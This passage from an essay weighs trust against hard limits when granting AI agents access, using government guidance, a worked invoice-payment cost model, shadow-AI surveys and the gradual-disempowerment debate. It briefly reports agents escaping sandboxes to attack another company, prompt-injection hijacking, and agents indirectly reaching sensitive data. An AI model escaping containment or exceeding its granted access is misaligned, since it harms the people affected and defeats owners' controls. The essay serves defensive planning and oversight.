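3. The less likely misbehaviour is, the less harm a given grant will do on average.
4. So an owner should widen access as the evidence improves and narrow it when the evidence gets worse.

The rival view is that an owner should set access so that misbehaviour would be tolerable:

1. Nobody can rule out misbehaviour by today's agents.
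2. An owner can often work out the worst an agent could do without knowing how likely it is.
3. Controls outside the agent can keep that worst case small.
4. If everyone affected could recover from the worst case, misbehaviour would not be a disaster, whatever caused it.
5. So an owner should grant access only up to the point where the worst case is bearable.

The two views often agree, but they conflict over some agents. People who base access on trust are more inclined to approve a well-tested agent that needs broad access, such as one that runs a payroll. People who focus on limiting access are more inclined to approve an untested agent that needs hardly any, such as a free model that sorts public photographs.

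Few people hold either view in its pure form. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent a trust score and lowering it after odd behaviour. But they also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containing the damage ahead of efficiency. Felipe Fernandez, a technology chief at the security company Fortinet Federal, leans further towards limits. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," he said at a conference in Washington in October 2026, according to MeriTalk. He wants controls outside the model and a switch to stop the agent. (Fortinet sells security products.)

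### Trust that nobody can measure

The argument from trust is weakest at its second premise. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, existing tests can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. They say these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. This is hard to reconcile with their advice about trust scores. A score that falls after odd behaviour helps only if the first failure is small, since it can't prevent a first failure that empties an account.

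More testing may never establish that a language model can be trusted to resist prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models don't keep the two apart, and the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls them "inherently confusable". It concludes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

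If the possible loss is small, an owner can decide how much access to grant an AI system using an upper bound on its failure rate instead of an exact figure. The owner can find that bound quickly when the system does the task often and its mistakes are visible.

### Limits that cost too much or don't hold

The argument from limits depends on controls that are effective and still leave the agent useful. An agent that can't make payments will never pay the wrong person, but it also can't do any of the payment work. According to The Record, a cyber security news site, the person who proposed one defence against prompt injection accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

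Other limits are written into policy but not consistently enforced. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* describes a survey by Delinea, which sells identity security products. Of the IT and security leaders surveyed, 99.7% said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI could reach. Only about 51% of organisations checked access against the policy as it happened, and 42% of the leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI's access when its session ended. Delinea benefits from such findings, but leaders seem unlikely to invent gaps in their own security.

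An owner can also miscalculate the worst case. Parisel gives the example of "gatekeeping", where an agent can't open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's request to open it. A reviewer who lists only the files the agent can read would estimate the possible loss as zero. Tested limits can also fail, as OpenAI's did when its agents escaped their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face.

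Limits therefore need testing too, though a company can test its bank's payment limit in an afternoon.

### A rule for one more permission

Both considerations fit into a rule for deciding whether to add a permission. Let *B* be the benefit it brings each month, *p* the probability that it leads to a failure in a given month, and *L* the loss from such a failure. The owner should grant the permission only if

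*B* > *p* × *L*

and the worst-case loss is bearable. The product *p* × *L* is the expected loss, meaning the average monthly loss over a very long period. A cautious owner can use the worst-case loss for *L* and the highest plausible failure rate for *p*.

The second condition is there because a company might not survive long enough to benefit from a good long-run average. For example, a grant of access could earn money in most months but bankrupt the company in the third year.

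*B* is the agent's benefit compared with the best alternative, which may be better than a clerk doing everything by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. If an ordinary program could pay the regular bills, *B* is only the agent's additional benefit over that program.

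### The invoice assistant

Suppose an AI assistant has prepared a company's payments for 24 months, and a clerk has checked and made them. In that time, the assistant prepared nothing that would have caused a serious loss. The company is considering letting it make payments without a clerk checking them, which would save $2,000 a month in staff time. The assistant, or someone who had hijacked it, could then send out $1,500,000 from the account and its credit line.

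The company could instead have the bank cap the assistant's payments at a total of $10,000 a month. A clerk would still make the larger payments, so the saving would fall to $1,600.

By the rule of three, 24 clean months leave a failure rate of up to about 3/24, or 12.5% a month, plausible. (The exact calculation gives 11.7%, which doesn't change the decision.)

| | No cap | $10,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
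| Monthly saving | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Worst-case loss | $1,500,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected monthly loss at a 12.5% failure rate | $187,500 | $1,250 |
| Is the saving larger than the expected loss? | No | Yes, by $350 |
| Could a company with $600,000 in reserve bear the worst case? | No | Yes |

Only the capped grant passes. Two years without a serious error is far too short a record to justify the uncapped one. To break even without a cap, the assistant would have to fail less than once in 750 months (1,500,000/2,000). Showing that with a clean record would take about 2,250 months, or more than 187 years.

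Counting a record in smaller units, such as payments instead of months, doesn't make it stronger evidence. If the assistant handled 2,000 payments a month, its record would contain 48,000 correct ones, and the highest plausible failure rate would be 3/48,000, or 1 in 16,000 payments. With 2,000 payments a month, the monthly rate is still 12.5%.

The company should also consider the cap separately, because removing it later would be a new grant. Removing it would save another $400 a month but add $1,490,000 to the possible loss. That is worthwhile only if the assistant fails less than once in 3,725 months, or about 310 years. Comparing the full $2,000 monthly saving with the risk would make the uncapped grant look better than it is.

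The 12.5% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. At 0.1%, the uncapped grant would have an expected loss of $1,500 a month and would pass the first test. But the company can't tell from its records whether the rate is that low, and the grant would still fail the second test because one bad month would bankrupt the company.

The capped grant passes by a small margin. After only 18 months without a failure, the plausible expected loss would have been about $1,667, more than the saving. The record is also weak evidence about attackers, who could push the failure rate towards 100%. The grant would be unprofitable in that case even with the cap, but the company would lose at most $10,000 in the first month and could then switch the assistant off.

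### When the loss is permanent or isn't money

An owner has to measure a benefit and an expected loss in the same unit to compare them, but there is no agreed price for a leaked diagnosis or a crushed hand. The person harmed may also have gained nothing from the access, like the stranger whose gym booking an agent cancelled. Whether the loss is bearable then depends on whether that person could bear it, and the owner should not decide that alone.

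An owner can compare grants of access without quantifying the harm from a disclosure. Suppose a clinic with 20,000 patients uses an agent to book appointments by telephone. The agent could have access to every record, or only to the record of the patient who is calling. If someone hijacks the agent, access to every record could expose all 20,000 patients at once, while the narrower access exposes only those who call before someone notices. The narrower grant loses little of the benefit, so the clinic should prefer it however harmful each disclosure would be.

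Permanent harm also makes monthly averages misleading. A company can earn back $10,000, but if nobody can undo a harm, what matters is the chance that it ever happens. With a constant failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in *n* months is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing each month has an 11% chance of failing at least once in ten years. If an organisation runs 50 such agents and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails in that time is more than 99%. If the harm from a failure would be intolerable, the organisation has to forbid the action that could cause it or require approval for each use.

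An owner can sometimes make an AI system's action reversible instead of preventing it. A bank can hold a payment for a day before sending it, and a computer can keep deleted files for a month. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sorting agents' actions by how serious, likely and reversible their effects are, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Leaked secrets and injuries can't be undone, so owners have to rely on prevention for those.

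### The Five Eyes advice

The most prominent case for strict limits comes from guidance published on 1 May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners from the other four countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal briefing, describes it as the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically about agents. The most restrictive of the guidance's more than 100 recommendations is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

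There is a good case for this advice. The agencies argue that greater autonomy worsens the effects of design flaws and careless settings, and that nobody has mature methods for testing or securing agents. Under the rule above, a low-risk task has a small *L*, so an owner can approve it without a good estimate of *p*. The advice is also easy to follow, which matters because many small organisations have nobody who could design a cap, test it and keep it working as their systems change.

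The agencies say this advice applies for now, until security practices and standards improve. They maintained it through the summer of 2026, when several AI companies disclosed serious incidents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security first published its edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July and was still revising it in September.

One drawback is that it can be hard to tell beforehand what is "low-risk", as the gym booking showed. The advice also rules out some grants that seem worth making. Payments and supplier accounts are sensitive by any ordinary definition, so a company that followed the advice would have to refuse even the capped invoice assistant.

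The agencies don't seem to expect every organisation to limit agents to low-risk tasks. They recommend requiring several agents and a person to agree before a high-stakes action, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. They also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some of the guidance is probably for organisations that already use agents for riskier work.

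Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC encourages "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption", but considers an agent ready for use only if the organisation can understand, monitor and contain what it does. Berger's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes alliance was also urging companies to adopt AI. Lawyers writing for Mondaq suggest that companies weigh the guidance against their other priorities, the pace of innovation and their own tolerance for risk. That is reasonable when a company would bear the losses itself, but less so when the data belongs to its customers.

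### What refusal costs

A company that refuses to give an agent access loses whatever the agent would have contributed. For the capped invoice assistant, that loss is $350 a month at the highest plausible failure rate and nearly $1,600 if the assistant is very reliable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC expects "significant benefits" from agents in repetitive, well-understood work, but the article gives no figure. At an agency that has lost staff, like the one where Rudolf Rojas works, the work may not get done without an agent.

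Refusing access may also fail to keep AI out. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* argues that saying no could be the biggest security risk, because staff will use AI anyway and hide it. "Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. If someone pastes a customer file into a chatbot on a personal account, the company's access rules don't apply, and investigators would have no company record to examine after a leak. DNV sells security advice, but this part of its argument is hard to dispute.

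Surveys agree that shadow AI is common, though not on how common:

- Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 American employees. It found that 59% used unapproved AI tools, including 93% of the executives and senior managers.
- HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* gives a lower figure from a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at larger organisations, of whom up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department.
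- In the Delinea survey, 76% of employees had at some point bypassed approval to use AI on work systems, as Help Net Security reports.

These figures don't show that refusal *causes* shadow AI. The best evidence that it does comes from a survey of 2,000 employees in the UK and the US by BlackFog, a security company (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). In the survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if their employer offered no approved option (TechIntelPro, *Shadow AI Risks Rise*, 2026). But people who consider this acceptable may not do it.

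The research firm Gartner got a contrary result in a larger survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026. Dynamic Business reports that 88% of those whose employers provided AI also used personal AI tools for work, mainly to save time. Approving a tool therefore doesn't end shadow AI. It might still reduce it, but only a comparison of similar companies with and without approved tools would show by how much.

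Most of this evidence also concerns AI tools in general, many of them chatbots. An employee who pastes text into a chatbot can leak it, but hasn't given the chatbot permission to make payments. The surveys are therefore much stronger evidence for offering staff an approved tool with limited access to information than for giving agents power to act.

Still, an owner should count the risk that refusal creates. Suppose that if the company refuses the capped assistant, there is a 1% chance each month that a clerk connects a personal assistant to the uncapped account. With the same pessimistic failure rate, the expected loss from refusing is 1% of $187,500, or $1,875 a month, compared with $1,250 from granting capped access. This conclusion depends on the 1% figure, which nobody has measured. But the figure would matter much less if the company had the bank apply the cap to the clerk's account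 too, because the cap would work whether or not anyone had told the company about the assistant.

### Many sensible grants

Suppose 100,000 companies apply the rule correctly, and each gives its agents only permissions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks and whose worst case it could withstand. After 20 years, agents decide most of what those companies buy, whom they hire and which suppliers they use. No company has made a mistake by its own standards, but people may have lost control of these decisions as a whole, which no single company was responsible for.

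Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought.
2. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes that need.
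3. Competition rewards those who hand over more. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. For instance, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.
5. People could eventually be unable to influence what happens to them, even if each AI has done what its instructions required.

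According to the paper, wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government funded by taxes on wages needs its citizens to work and cooperate. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead, it might treat citizens as some oil-rich states do, with less regard for what they want. Paying everyone an income from those taxes would keep people fed, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed their work or cooperation.

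Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value people give up by keeping a limit, the more reason they have to get around it. The invoice cap creates the same incentive on a small scale. A rival that removes its own cap saves another $400 a month, and in most months nothing goes wrong.

Competition may weaken human judgment before agents replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI. If those teams are more productive, their work could spread even if it no longer reflects their members' own values.

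*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, disputes much of this. The notes argue that if machines did all the work, the income would go to their human owners. The likely result would be extreme inequality, with some people still firmly in charge. For everyone to lose control, the AI would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from those of the people it served. Otherwise, leaders could ask an honest AI whether they were about to lose power, and act on the answer. The notes' guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

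This is a strong objection to the claim about *all* of humanity, but it would be little comfort to most people, who own few machines.

The notes also question whether handing over decisions is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to a trustworthy AI that would decide better could be "a grave mistake". This is the argument from trust on the largest scale, and its second premise is no easier to establish, because nobody has a test that could show an AI to be trustworthy enough for a decision people couldn't reverse.

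People also disagree about whether honest advice would be enough. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that people might fail to cooperate even if each had a perfectly loyal AI. For example, states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat, but the diplomats could outmanoeuvre each other instead of reaching a deal. The author isn't certain, and says the outcome depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes more intelligent together.

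Other critics doubt that people would stay passive for so long. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. Historically, people have organised against changes they disliked, and governments have changed course. Jedlička doesn't conclude that the future is safe, since the conflict over AI could itself be severe. But the objection weakens any forecast that simply extends present trends.

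A gradual process also gives people time to respond, provided they can still go back. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), dependence on AI doesn't have to disempower people, and a loss of influence is permanent only if they have no realistic way to restore it. A company can lose the ability to work without an agent even though it keeps the formal right to withdraw the agent's access. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people for jobs they plan to automate, sometimes before the automation works. If the last clerk who understands the accounts has left, the company can't switch off its invoice assistant and still pay suppliers.

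A company can guard against depending on AI agents to pay its invoices by having staff pay them for one week each year. It would find out whether staff could still do the work and whether anyone still understood the payments. But the week costs money, and a competitor that skips it will have lower costs until it needs to switch its agents off.
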